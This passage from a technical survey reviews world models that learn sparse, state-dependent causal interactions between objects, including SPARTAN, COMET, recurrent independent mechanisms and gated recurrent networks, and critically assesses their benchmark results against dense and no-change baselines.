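*ELDEN* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the partial derivatives of a trained dynamics network, which measure influence directly. If a small change in the gripper's position changes the prediction for puck 1 by more than a threshold, ELDEN records an arrow from the gripper to puck 1. It trains several networks and rewards the agent for visiting states where their arrows differ, so the agent seeks out contacts it hasn't yet learned to model.

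Dense networks trained in the ordinary way have many small nonzero derivatives where the true value is zero, as they did for the simulated robots. ELDEN therefore penalises the size of the derivatives during training. Lei and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation beyond simple environments with known state variables. Each training step has to compute how the outputs respond to the inputs, and then how those responses change with the network's weights.

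Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) limit the number of graphs in *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization*. Their model learns a codebook, a short list of graphs, and assigns each combination of state and action to one entry. On the table, one entry might represent free motion and another the gripper pushing puck 1. The model learns each graph's arrows from all the recordings assigned to that entry. The paper also gives theoretical guarantees about when the method recovers the right graphs.

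The difficulty is the number of possible combinations of contacts. The gripper and three pucks form six pairs, so there are up to $2^6=64$ combinations. The robot and ten boxes form 55 pairs, so there are up to $2^{55}$, or about 36 quadrillion. Geometry rules out most of these, but still leaves far too many for a short list.

### Deciding one pair at a time

SPARTAN, the model that Lei and colleagues built, avoids the list by deciding separately for each pair of objects whether information may pass. It is a transformer with one token per object. In an ordinary attention layer, token $i$ produces a query $q_i$, and each token $j$ produces a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The match between query and key determines how much of $v_j$ reaches token $i$. SPARTAN adds a switch,

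$$A_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the match into a probability between 0 and 1. If the switch comes out as 0, token $i$ receives nothing from token $j$ in that layer. The draw itself has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation to it.

A switch in the first layer depends on only two objects, so SPARTAN can check for contacts one pair at a time, as the coverage argument requires. This advantage is weaker in later layers, where each token may already contain information from several others.

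### Counting routes through two layers

Information can also travel indirectly. Take the gripper, puck 1 and puck 2, in that order, with rows for receivers and columns for senders. Suppose that puck 1 receives from the gripper in the first layer, and puck 2 receives from puck 1 in the second:

$$A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

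Each token also carries its own content forward, which adds the identity matrix $I$ to each layer. Multiplying the layers gives the path matrix,

$$\bar A=(A^{(2)}+I)(A^{(1)}+I)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1 in the bottom left corner represents the route from the gripper to puck 2 through puck 1, although neither layer connects the gripper to puck 2 directly. If the layers are in the opposite order, that entry is 0, because puck 2 receives information from puck 1 before any information from the gripper has reached puck 1.

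The entries count routes, so they can exceed 1. If puck 1 receives from the gripper in both layers, the entry for that pair is 2. If every switch is on, including those from each token to itself, the entry for every pair of different objects is 5. SPARTAN's penalty is the sum of all the entries, so closing one of the five routes lowers it. A penalty on the number of dependencies would stay the same until the last route closed, so it would give training a much weaker signal.

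### The fewest routes for a target error

Lei and colleagues found that a fixed penalty weight was hard to set, and that too high a weight left the model with no connections at all. They therefore minimised the number of routes subject to a limit on the prediction error:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\big[|\bar A|\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[\mathcal L]\le\tau.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\mathcal L$ is the prediction error and $\tau$ is the error of a fully connected model. In practice, training minimises

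$$\mathbb E\big[|\bar A|\big]+\lambda\big(\mathbb E[\mathcal L]-\tau\big)$$

and adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes. In this formula $\lambda$ multiplies the error instead of the sparsity term. It starts high, so at first the model mainly learns to predict. Once the error falls below the target, $\lambda$ shrinks and the model begins to close routes.

The user chooses an acceptable error instead of a penalty per arrow. This doesn't require knowing the true graph, unlike the experimenters' method of choosing thresholds for Causal Dynamics Learning, but it does require training the dense model first. Similar prediction errors for SPARTAN and a dense transformer are therefore largely a result of the training objective.

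### Pong, a physics game and real traffic

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN on three datasets. Interventional Pong is a version of the video game with a ball, two paddles and a score. The paddles follow the ball, so the arrows from the ball to the paddles are almost always active. A paddle affects the ball only when they collide, and the ball affects the score only when it crosses the left or right edge. CREATE is a two-dimensional physics simulator with bouncing balls, a wall, a ladder that balls can climb and a cannon that launches them. The third dataset consists of real traffic recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset, with about 50 vehicles and 800 map lines in each scene. The model predicts the next nine seconds of motion for the vehicle at the centre from up to one second of past motion.

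The comparison models were a transformer without switches and, in the two simulated worlds, a network with a learned fixed graph. Error units differ between datasets, and lower is better in every column.

| Dataset | Model | Prediction error | Graph distance | Change in error after removing irrelevant objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Pong | SPARTAN | 8.60 | 1.51 | 24.5% |
| Interventional Pong | Transformer | 8.83 | 6.37 | 1,140.2% |
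| Interventional Pong | Fixed graph | 11.36 | 5.42 | 22.2% |
| CREATE | SPARTAN | 246.6 | 1.17 | 28.6% |
| CREATE | Transformer | 265.5 | 6.29 | 138.2% |
| CREATE | Fixed graph | 277.4 | 8.77 | 73.6% |
| Traffic | SPARTAN | 0.52 | 6.84 | 13.9% |
| Traffic | Transformer | 0.51 | 10.6 | 32.8% |

SPARTAN predicted about as well as the transformer, slightly better in the simulated worlds and slightly worse in traffic. Its graphs were much closer to the true ones, even though Lei and colleagues chose the attention threshold that gave the transformer its best graph distance, a choice that requires knowing the true graphs. The transformer's false arrows in Pong included one from the score to the ball.

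The Pong distances would be easier to judge against the score of a graph with no arrows between objects. Such a graph would miss the ball's two arrows to the paddles, the arrow for an occasional collision or goal, and any arrow that represents a change in the rules. If the distance leaves out each object's arrow to itself, this graph might score about three. SPARTAN's 1.51 would still be better, but by less than the comparison with 6.37 suggests.

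All three tasks are also easier than learning from raw video. In the simulated worlds, Lei and colleagues supplied masks that show which pixels belong to which object, and drew trails behind the balls to reveal their motion. None of the models received an agent's action as an input, so the tests don't show whether SPARTAN learns the effects of actions.

### Removing objects that should not matter

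The last column of the table shows how much the prediction error changed, in either direction, when Lei and colleagues removed every object that was not a true parent of the one being predicted. Removing these objects should not affect a model with the right graph. SPARTAN's error changed far less than the transformer's on all three datasets, which is better evidence for sparsity than the prediction errors themselves.

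The 1,140 per cent figure is probably too high as a measure of how much the transformer relied on false causes. The training scenes in Pong always contained the same four objects, so a scene with some of them missing was unfamiliar in itself. Also, attention weights add up to 1, so removing one object increases the weights on the rest. In the traffic data, where the number of vehicles varies from scene to scene, the transformer's error changed by only 33 per cent.

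In Pong, the fixed-graph model was about as robust as SPARTAN, although its graph distance was nearly as bad as the transformer's, so a poor graph score doesn't always go with poor robustness. Lei and colleagues attribute its robustness to the game's nearly constant graph. In CREATE, where contacts form and break, the fixed-graph model was much less robust than SPARTAN. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the graph should depend on the state, though the two models also differ in architecture.

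For traffic, the "true" graph came from people who judged which vehicles mattered to the central one. Lei and colleagues call these labels subjective and treat them as a qualitative reference. SPARTAN's distance of 6.84 therefore measures how far its graph is from human judgments. Labelling is hard even for a careful person, because in nine seconds one car can influence another through several cars in between.

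The removal test in traffic also included a transformer in which each token could attend only to its nearest neighbours. Its error changed by 25.5 per cent, compared with 13.9 per cent for SPARTAN. Distance is a poor guide to which cars matter, since a car far ahead can matter more than a nearby one in the opposite lane. However, SPARTAN took up to two weeks to train on four processors, compared with less than one week for the original traffic model.

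### Adapting from five recordings

SPARTAN can also represent changes in an environment's rules. In the simulated worlds, Lei and colleagues trained it on several versions of each environment. In one version of Pong, for example, gravity acts on the left side of the field, and in another the left paddle moves away from the ball. Each version has its own learned vector, which the model receives as an extra token. The switches determine which objects that token can affect, and the sparsity penalty also applies to the arrows from the token to those objects. Training therefore favors explaining each change through few objects, in line with the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis.

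At test time, the model received five recordings from a version but was not given the version's identity. It kept its weights fixed and adjusted only a new vector, which in Pong has 32 numbers, until its predictions fitted the recordings. For versions from training, SPARTAN's error often matched its error when it was given the version's identity. It also had the lowest error in new versions, which combined two familiar changes in Pong and changed the number of objects in CREATE.

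The transformer instead adapted by adjusting its weights to the five recordings. With so little data, tuning a large network is likely to do worse than tuning 32 numbers, whatever the network's graph looks like. The fixed-graph model tuned a vector and also did worse than SPARTAN, but it was the least accurate model even before adaptation. To isolate the effect of sparsity, one would have to give a dense transformer the same kind of vector.

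Adjusting only the vector has a drawback too. Lei and colleagues point out that if the ball began to teleport, there might be no vector for that behaviour, whereas a model that changes its weights could learn it with enough data.

### Training without the penalty

Petri, Asprino and Gangemi (2025), in *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention*, came close to making the missing comparison. They used Interventional Pong with supplied object masks, eleven versions of the rules and the same kind of penalty on routes. Their main model uses a state space layer to update a running memory of each object separately, then applies attention between the objects. They also built a transformer version and trained both models with and without the penalty.

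| Model | Squared error of predicted images | Graph distance |
|---|---|---|
| State space model, with penalty | $2.90\times10^{-4}$ | 1.41 |
| State space model, no penalty | $3.46\times10^{-4}$ | 16.40 |
| Transformer, with penalty | $5.27\times10^{-4}$ | 11.15 |
| Transformer, no penalty | $5.34\times10^{-4}$ | 16.81 |

Without the penalty, the state space model's graph had arrows between all pairs of objects, so it could not distinguish active dependencies from inactive ones. Yet the model's error rose by only 19 per cent, and the transformer's by about 1 per cent. Changing the architecture affected the predictions much more than changing the penalty.

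All four models adapted to each version of the rules by tuning a vector while the other weights stayed fixed. The dense state space model remained fairly accurate when adapted in the same way as the sparse one, which suggests that the choice of what to tune accounts for some of SPARTAN's lead over the transformer. The two tests are not equivalent, though, because Petri and colleagues used a tenth of the data from each version for adaptation instead of five recordings.

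A much better graph can improve prediction very little. Suppose that a puck's true next position is $x_1$, and that a dense model predicts $x_1+0.01x_2$, where $x_2$ is the position of an unrelated puck. If $x_2$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the recordings, the false term adds 0.0001 to the average squared error. If the rest of the squared error is 0.01, that is a 1 per cent increase. Yet the same term counts as one wrong arrow in the graph distance. The term causes a large error only when $x_2$ moves far outside its usual range. At $x_2=100$, for example, the prediction is wrong by 1.

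A better graph does not necessarily improve predictions in familiar conditions, and a dense model may predict just as well with a very poor graph. Seven of the eleven versions in the Pong experiment had appeared in training, and the other four mostly recombined familiar rules, so false arrows in the graph were unlikely to cause large prediction errors.

The transformer results also suggest that the method may not transfer easily. Petri and colleagues modelled their sparse transformer on SPARTAN, but its graph distance was 11.15, compared with the 1.51 reported for SPARTAN. They attributed the gap to differences in implementation, since the code for SPARTAN's experiments had not been released. One possible difference is in the attention formula. Petri and colleagues' version normalises the attention weights over all the objects, including those whose switches are off. In a program that followed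 this formula literally, a switched-off object would still slightly change the weights on the others, so a zero in the path matrix would not fully remove its influence.

### Choosing contacts by trial and error

*Causal Process Models* (Orujlu, Gumbsch et al., 2025) replaces SPARTAN's smooth approximation with reinforcement learning, which can learn from the outcomes of discrete choices. Small decision-making agents inside the world model choose the arrows at each step.

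The model represents an interaction as a separate "force" node. When ball 1 hits ball 2, one agent connects both balls to a force node, and another selects which of the balls the force affects. Ball 3, which touches nothing, keeps only its arrow to its own next state. Each force node connects to exactly two objects and can affect only those two, although the effects can be unequal. These constraints rule out many implausible graphs and keep the number of choices manageable.

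Selecting objects in pairs also limits what the model can represent in one step. When the gripper presses a row of three touching pucks, the model can create a force for each touching pair, but it computes each force only from the states of those two objects and the force's previous value. Puck 3 therefore can't affect puck 1 within the same step. Orujlu and colleagues say the agents could be extended to select larger groups, but they did not test this.

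The model also separates the information that passes along an arrow from that which determines whether the arrow exists. It divides each object's representation according to whether a property affects other objects, whether the agents use it to choose arrows, and whether it can change. A ball's mass affects a collision but stays the same, while its colour may change with the lighting but doesn't affect the collision. The agents need the balls' positions to identify which are about to collide.

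Orujlu and colleagues report that the model predicted physical interactions significantly better than dense graph models, especially over longer horizons and with different numbers of objects. They also present it as more efficient, because it computes only the interactions that take place. The agents still have to consider all the objects to decide which interactions take place, so part of the computation grows with the number of objects.

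### Hiding objects instead of removing arrows

A sparsity penalty discourages a model from using other objects when predicting each object. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, worry instead that a model will use them too little, predicting each object from its own past and ignoring interactions. This is a reasonable concern when contacts are rare, since a model that always predicts free motion is right most of the time.

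One remedy is to hide some objects during training. The model receives a hidden object's position in the first frame of a short video clip, but must infer its later states from the other objects. It must also predict the future of the whole scene. If a cube strikes a hidden ball, for example, the cube's change of direction helps indicate where the ball went. After training, no objects are hidden.

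The method was tested on CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of colliding objects with questions about them. The model extended each video from 128 to 160 frames, and a separate network learned to answer the questions from the result. On counterfactual questions, about what would have happened if something had been different, the same architecture trained without hidden objects got 47.68 per cent right. Hiding one or two of its seven object vectors during training raised this only to about 50 per cent, but hiding three raised it to 63.60 per cent and hiding four to 68.81 per cent.

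The architecture was the same throughout, so the improvement must come from hiding objects. A model can therefore get better at tasks involving interactions without any penalty on arrows. The improvement isn't evidence that the model simulated the alternative events correctly, because the question-answering network worked from videos of what actually happened and their predicted continuations. The removal test on SPARTAN was more direct because it changed the scene and measured the new predictions.

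Hiding objects may also encourage false arrows. If pucks 1 and 2 always travel side by side, a model can best predict a hidden puck 1 from puck 2, although neither moves the other. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues use "causal" to mean predictive dependencies that run forward in time and remain stable when objects are hidden, and they do not claim that the model identifies the true graph.

Their model doesn't need to be given object masks, which is a practical advantage over SPARTAN. It gets its object vectors from an encoder that learned to divide videos into objects without labels. But if that encoder merges two touching pucks into a single vector, the contact between them disappears from the graph, and neither a penalty nor hidden objects can restore it.

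### When the sparsest graph leaves out a real contact

Even with perfect object masks, a penalty on arrows can make the model drop the arrow for a real contact. If the gripper pushes puck 1 across the table at a constant speed, the puck's own position and velocity are enough to predict its next position, so the model can switch off the arrow from the gripper without increasing its error. The arrow is needed only when the push begins or the gripper changes speed. If a planner used the model in the middle of the push to predict what would happen if the gripper stopped, the prediction would be wrong unless the model switched the arrow back on for a combination of speeds that was rare in its training data.

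Recordings in which the gripper varies its speed at random during contact would help the model learn that the puck's motion depends on the gripper, because the puck's own past motion would no longer be enough for a good prediction. More recordings of steady pushes would not help, because the sparser graph, which leaves out this dependency, fits them perfectly.

An identifiability guarantee is a proof that, under stated conditions, enough data rule out such mistakes. Lei and colleagues do not give one for SPARTAN. They note that earlier work has guarantees for local graphs, but leave open what conditions are needed when the number and kinds of objects vary between scenes.

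In *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026) give a criterion for when recordings of a system determine its hidden parameters, such as mass and friction, up to relabelling and smooth rescaling. They prove that local graphs give guarantees at least as strong as those from the fixed graph. The example of three pucks on a table shows why this is plausible. In the fixed graph, every puck can influence every other, so the masses of all three may affect any puck's motion. But a collision between pucks 1 and 2 alone depends only on their two masses, and a model that knows which arrows are active can use that fact to tell the masses apart. In experiments on four synthetic systems, they found that local structure was often necessary to recover all the parameters.

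## Modules and gates that act only when needed

SPARTAN and the other models in the last section infer at each step which objects affect which. An alternative that needs no explicit graph is to design the network so that only part of it can change at once. The main designs of this kind date from 2019 to 2022, and later experiments have cast doubt on some explanations for why they worked.

### Modules that compete for the input

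A recurrent network carries a memory, its hidden state, from one step to the next. Ordinarily, every entry in the memory can affect every other entry. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, point out that this makes unrelated processes hard to keep apart. If a network uses 600 entries to track six separate processes, training has to set five-sixths of the 360,000 connections between entries to exactly zero. Their design leaves those connections out from the start. It divides the memory among modules with separate weights, and only some modules update at each step:

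1. Every module compares its memory with the current input, a list of elements such as parts of an image. The model adds a row of zeros to this list. Attention weights, which sum to 1, set how much the module reads from each element and how much from the zeros.
2. The model activates a fixed number of modules, those with the least weight on the zeros. This selection is the "competition".
3. Each active module updates its memory using its own weights and what it has read. Every inactive module $k$ keeps its memory, so $h_{t+1,k}=h_{t,k}$.
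4. The active modules read from the memories of all the modules, including the inactive ones, through a second round of attention.

In symbols, module $k$ reads

$$A_k=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{h_{t,k}W^q_k\,(XW^e)^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)XW^v$$

in the first step, where $X$ is the input with its extra row, the $W$ matrices are learned and $d$ is the length of each key. The exchange in the fourth step is limited mainly because inactive modules receive nothing. An active module can still read a little from every other module, since soft attention rarely produces a weight of exactly zero.

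This design was particularly well suited to one test, in which the network received a short sequence of characters, then a run of blanks, and had to reproduce the characters. An inactive module can hold the characters for any number of blanks because nothing overwrites them. After training with 50 blanks, the modular network made no errors with 200. A standard recurrent network (an LSTM) with the same memory size had a cross-entropy loss of 3.56, and a transformer had a loss of 0.54.

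In another test of the effect of selecting modules, the networks read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time, at a resolution of 14 by 14, and then had to classify larger versions. The table gives the percentage they classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Model | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
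| Six modules, all active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

Activating four modules instead of six helped a lot on the larger images, but activating five did worse than activating all six. So the benefit depends on choosing the right number, though with three runs, some of the differences may be due to chance.

The modular network also predicted bouncing balls better than an LSTM when the number of balls changed after training. Doubling the LSTM's memory did not substantially change the gap. In Atari games, Goyal and colleagues found that an agent whose modules did not compete for input did much worse than the full design but still better than an agent with an LSTM. So part of the advantage came from dividing the network into modules that communicate by attention.

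### A few rules for a few objects

In that design, each module has both its own memory and its own dynamics, so a module that has learned how one ball bounces cannot apply that knowledge to a second ball. *Neural Production Systems* (Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) separates memory from dynamics. The idea comes from the production systems of 1980s AI, which stored knowledge as condition-action rules. Each object has a vector, called a slot, and each rule is a small network that any slot can use.

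To update an object, the model first selects one rule for it by attention, then one other object as context. If the object's slot is $V_p$, the context is $V_c$ and the rule's network is $f_r$, the update is

$$V_p\leftarrow V_p+f_r(V_p,V_c).$$

In the parallel version, every object selects a rule at each step, which can be a null rule that leaves the object unchanged. In the sequential version, the model selects one object and one rule, applies the rule, and can repeat this several times within a step.

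The better version depended on the scene. For stacks of three falling blocks, which touch most of the time, the parallel version had an error of 1.250 over the 15 steps used in training, against 1.254 for a dense model of all pairs and 1.68 for the sequential version. Over 30 steps, the errors were 5.41, 6.38 and 5.80 respectively. For bouncing balls, which seldom collide, the sequential version was best. When the number of balls rose from four to between six and eight, it scored 0.355 (higher is better), against 0.263 for a dense model and 0.200 for the parallel version. The results for balls average only two runs. A user would need to know roughly how often objects interact before choosing a version, and Didolkar and colleagues leave combining the two to future work.

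They also tested whether rules specialize. They gave the model pairs of points before and after one of four operations, such as adding one point's horizontal coordinate to the other's. The model learned to use a different rule for each operation without being told which one had been applied. The task was simple and used one fixed set of operations, and the result did not carry over to harder settings.

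### Graphs of different shapes

Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, built two environments where the experimenter can choose the causal graph: a chemistry world and a grid where heavier blocks push lighter ones. The models had to learn from images, using 1,000 sequences of random actions. Wang and colleagues later used similar versions of both environments to test their method for finding causal arrows.

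The comparison included monolithic models, which do not represent objects separately; a graph neural network, which models every pair of objects with shared weights; and a modular model, which represents each object separately and has directed interactions between them. The modular model did best on almost all the chemistry graphs. In the block world, the graph neural network did well with three blocks but much worse with five. The modular model handled five blocks better, although its ranking scores for predictions ten steps ahead also fell, from over 90 to about 50. These scores measure whether a predicted state is closer to the true outcome than to other outcomes.

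This is evidence for modularity more than for sparsity, because the modular model takes all the other objects into account when it predicts each one. The results also show that the number of arrows is a poor guide to how hard a graph is to learn. With five objects, a chain and a collider, in which four objects influence the fifth, both have four arrows, but the chain was much harder to learn, as was the full graph with ten arrows. In a chain, recolouring the first object can change all the others within one step, so one object can affect the other in ten pairs, as many as in the full graph. On the collider, a monolithic autoencoder did well, as did the modular model.

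Ke and colleagues also had agents use the models to reach goals, such as a particular arrangement of blocks. Most models had fairly good ranking scores in the block world, but most did only slightly better than random actions at reaching the goals, especially with more blocks.

### Do the modules specialise?

The usual explanation for the success of modular networks was that each module learns one part of the environment's dynamics. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on artificial data where they knew the correct division. In the simplest version, each example has two inputs and a label $c$ that states which rule applies:

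$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2.$$

The experimenters trained about 20,000 models of four kinds on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. The first kind was monolithic, and the other three were modular, with as many modules as there were rules. In the second kind, ordinary modular networks, the gates that weight the modules received both the inputs and the label. In the third, the gates received only the label. In the fourth, the experimenters assigned the correct module to each rule.

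One measure of failure is collapse, where the network neglects some modules. If $p(m)$ is the share of the work done by module $m$, out of $R$ modules, the collapse of the least used one is

$$C=1-R\min_m p(m).$$

This measure is 0 if all modules are used equally and 1 if any module is never used. A low value doesn't show that the modules have specialized, because gates that choose at random also score 0, so Mittal and colleagues also measured how far the pattern of use was from one in which each rule has its own module.

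Networks with the correct assignment performed best in most experiments, on familiar data as well as on inputs with a wider spread or longer sequences. Their advantage was largest when there were many rules. But networks that had to learn the assignment usually beat monolithic ones by only a small margin, and with few rules the monolithic ones were often as good or better. Collapse and poor specialisation got worse as the number of rules grew. Showing the gates only the label helped slightly, even though they then only had to learn which module goes with which label.

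These experiments used a new sample at every training step, so they could not show whether modules help a network learn from limited data. They also used generic, untuned settings. Still, they are good evidence that giving a network modules does not ensure that they specialise. Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, describe a common explanation for collapse, in which a module that is slightly better early in training gets more of the examples and improves further, while the others hardly learn. Their method reduces the problem by training the modules and the controller that selects them for many steps before reassigning examples.

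### Training only the most accurate module

Lei, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *Compete and Compose*, changed how the modules learn. Their model, COMET, has $M$ small networks, called mechanisms, each of which predicts how an object changes given its own state and that of one other object. During training, the model tries every combination of mechanism and context object, compares the predictions with what happened, and updates only the mechanism that was most accurate. For object $i$, the loss is

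$$\mathcal L_i=\min_{m,j}\, d\big(z_i^t+\Delta z_i^t(m,j),\; z_i^{t+1}\big),$$

where $m$ is the mechanism, $j$ is the context object and $d$ is the distance between the predicted and actual next states. If one mechanism predicts a sliding puck to within 0.01 and another to within 0.2, only the first learns from that example. The second remains free to specialise in collisions.

This selection can also collapse, so that a single mechanism is selected most of the time. Two changes made training more reliable. All the mechanisms learned equally at first, and later each one learned from several consecutive steps only if it was the most accurate over them.

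The selection uses the true next state, which is unavailable at prediction time. So in a second phase, COMET keeps its mechanisms fixed and trains a classifier to choose the right mechanism and context object from the current state. Adapting to a new environment means training only this classifier.

The experiments used simulated particles, traffic and team sports, each with several versions in which objects behaved differently. In one traffic version, blue cars could ignore red lights. COMET's mechanisms largely matched the true kinds of interaction, such as stopping at a light. Neural Production Systems had cleanly separated four arithmetic operations, but when it was trained on the same mixture of environments as COMET, with their conflicting dynamics, it learned rules that had no clear relation to the true interactions.

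With little data from a new environment, COMET predicted particles and traffic better than models that adjusted all their weights. With enough data, their errors were similar. In team sports, a dense graph neural network did better than COMET, probably because a player's behaviour depends on many others and each COMET mechanism takes input from only one. COMET also can't learn a new kind of interaction in its second phase, and none of the tests included actions by an agent.

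### A memory that seldom changes

The modular designs limit how many parts of a model act at once. Other researchers instead penalised how often the memory changes, which corresponds to temporal sparsity. Standard recurrent networks with gates replace a fraction of each memory entry at each step, and this fraction can get close to zero but never reaches it. If a gate replaces 1 per cent of an entry at each step, only about 37 per cent of the original value is left after 100 steps.

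GateL0RD, the network of Gumbsch and colleagues, has gates that can close completely. From the input $x_t$ and the previous memory, one small network $g$ controls the gate and another, $r$, proposes new contents:

$$s_t\sim\mathcal N\big(g(x_t,h_{t-1}),\Sigma\big),\qquad \Lambda(s)=\max(0,\tanh s),$$

$$h_t=h_{t-1}+\Lambda(s_t)\odot\big(r(x_t,h_{t-1})-h_{t-1}\big).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. When an entry of $s_t$ is zero or negative, the corresponding entry of the memory stays unchanged. Training minimises the prediction error plus $\lambda$ for every gate that opens. The output also depends directly on the current input, so the memory only has to store information missing from that input.

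In one experiment, each network received the first two positions of a billiard ball and predicted the next 50. When the networks were trained on the true position at every step, only GateL0RD made reasonable predictions over the whole sequence. It updated its estimate of the ball's velocity mainly at bounces. The other networks seemed to keep correcting theirs from the true positions, which they no longer had in the test. Training partly on their own predictions helped all the networks, though GateL0RD still had the lowest average error. Penalty strengths $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.01 gave similar errors, so the design of the gates may account for much of the benefit.

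Another experiment tested generalisation more directly. An agent could walk to a terminal, after which its actions also moved a robot in another room. In the training data, the actions grew larger over time. In a new test set they were uniformly random, so the link between time and size disappeared. The errors of two standard gated networks on this test set rose as training went on, while GateL0RD's stayed low. GateL0RD changed only one memory entry when the agent gained control of the robot. A third task required the network to remember a hidden sheep's position for more than 30 steps, and only the planner using GateL0RD caught the sheep in over half of the attempts. In a further experiment, Gumbsch and colleagues found that the penalty does harm when the hidden state changes continuously.

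Jain, Sujit and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating*, applied the idea to world models that learn from images. They modified DreamerV2, then a leading agent of this type, by making its gates binary. Entry $i$ of the memory is either replaced or kept exactly:

$$h_{t,i}=\begin{cases}\tilde h_{t,i} & \text{with probability } \tilde u_{t,i},\\ h_{t-1,i} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

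The network computes the opening probabilities $\tilde u_t$ and the proposed contents $\tilde h_t$ from the previous memory and the current input. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far $\tilde u_t$ is from a fixed probability $\kappa$. It therefore encourages gates to open at the rate $\kappa$ rather than as rarely as possible. If $\kappa=0.3$, a gate that opens 5 per cent of the time has about the same penalty as one that opens 60 per cent of the time.

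To test this model, Jain and colleagues built an arena in which an agent sees only the area around it and has to push objects to a goal. In the smallest arena, agents with DreamerV2 failed to deliver 14.7 per cent of the objects they had found, compared with 1.4 per cent for the sparse version. With two randomly moving distractors, the figures were 35.9 and 9.7 per cent. The advantage was smaller in a medium-sized arena without distractors, where the figures were 33.7 and 25.0 per cent. On standard robot control tasks, the sparse version usually did as well as DreamerV2 or better, with large gains on a four-legged robot and on spinning an object with a finger. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the entries in the sparse model's memory do not correspond to separate factors of the environment, so an unchanged entry does not represent an unchanged object.

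### The prediction that nothing moves

If most of a scene stays still, a model can have a low average error without predicting any motion correctly. Thakkar, Shah and Gote (2026), in *Modeling What Changes*, provide an unusually clear example. They simulated a tabletop on which a pusher moved among three, five or eight boxes. Their model has a gate for each box that decides whether it will move, and a second network that predicts by how much. With $p_i$ for the current position and angle of box $i$, $g_i$ for its gate and $\Delta_i$ for the predicted movement, the prediction is

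$$\hat p'_i=\begin{cases}p_i+\Delta_i & \text{if } g_i=1,\\ p_i & \text{if } g_i=0.\end{cases}$$

If the gate is closed, the model copies the box exactly. All the boxes share the same two networks. The training loss combines the gate's classification error, the error in $\Delta_i$ for boxes that moved, and a penalty on the average number of open gates. The gate learns from labels that record which boxes moved. These labels are easy to compute from known positions but not from camera images.

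Averaged over three training runs, the gated model's error was 2.5 to 4.6 times lower than that of a dense network that predicted all the boxes' positions and angles together. The gated model also had 8.6 to 11.1 times fewer parameters, though it took longer to run. Shrinking the dense network to the same size did not reduce its error. Comparison with the no-change baseline, which predicts that every box stays where it is, gives a very different impression. The table shows errors from one of the runs.

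| Boxes | Dense, all boxes | Gated, all boxes | No change, all boxes | Gated, moving boxes | No change, moving boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.367 | 0.116 | 0.128 | 0.312 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 0.318 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.426 | 0.446 |
| 8 | 0.354 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.466 | 0.470 |

With eight boxes, the gated model was no better overall than predicting that nothing moves, and less than 1 per cent better on the boxes that moved. With three boxes, it was about 10 per cent better on those that moved. Telling the model which boxes moved made no real difference to these errors, so its main weakness was predicting how far and in what direction they moved. The error combines metres and radians, so a turn of 0.3 radians counts six times as much as a shift of 5 centimetres, and the score may be a poor measure of how well the model predicts position.

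### Separating still boxes from moving ones

If a share $q$ of the boxes moves in a typical step, the overall error is

$$e=q\,e_{\text{moving}}+(1-q)\,e_{\text{still}}.$$

The no-change baseline has almost no error on still boxes, so the table implies that $q$ is about 0.37 with three boxes and 0.17 with eight. As the number of boxes grows, the average depends more on predicting no change for the still ones. With three boxes, the dense network's error on still boxes was 0.211, compared with 0.001 for the gated model.

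The formula implies that the dense network's error on moving boxes was about 0.63, nearly twice the error of predicting no motion. It also implies that moving boxes account for almost half of the gated model's lead in the three-box scene, although Thakkar and colleagues attribute that lead entirely to the still boxes. The dense network did badly on both still and moving boxes, which is visible only when their errors are reported separately.

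The sparsity penalty contributed little. In a three-box test, raising its weight from 0 to 1 reduced the overall error only from 0.146 to 0.143, but the F1 score for detecting which boxes moved fell from 0.873 to 0.815. The benefit came from a gate trained on labels and from the ability to copy a box exactly.

Over 20 steps, with each prediction fed back into the model, the gated model was 3.4 to 6.4 times more accurate than the dense one but less accurate than a baseline that predicts no motion. With three boxes, its error was 0.373, against 0.277 for the baseline. However, a gated model trained on scenes with a fixed number of boxes could detect which boxes moved almost as well in scenes with a different number.

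Planning is a separate test, because the no-change baseline gives a planner no basis for choosing which way to push a box. The planner had to bring a box to within 5 centimetres of a goal. It succeeded every time with the true simulator, but at first it failed every time with either learned model. The gated model's gates stayed closed in the nearly motionless situations that the planner evaluated, and the dense model predicted that boxes would move 5 to 10 centimetres without anything touching them.

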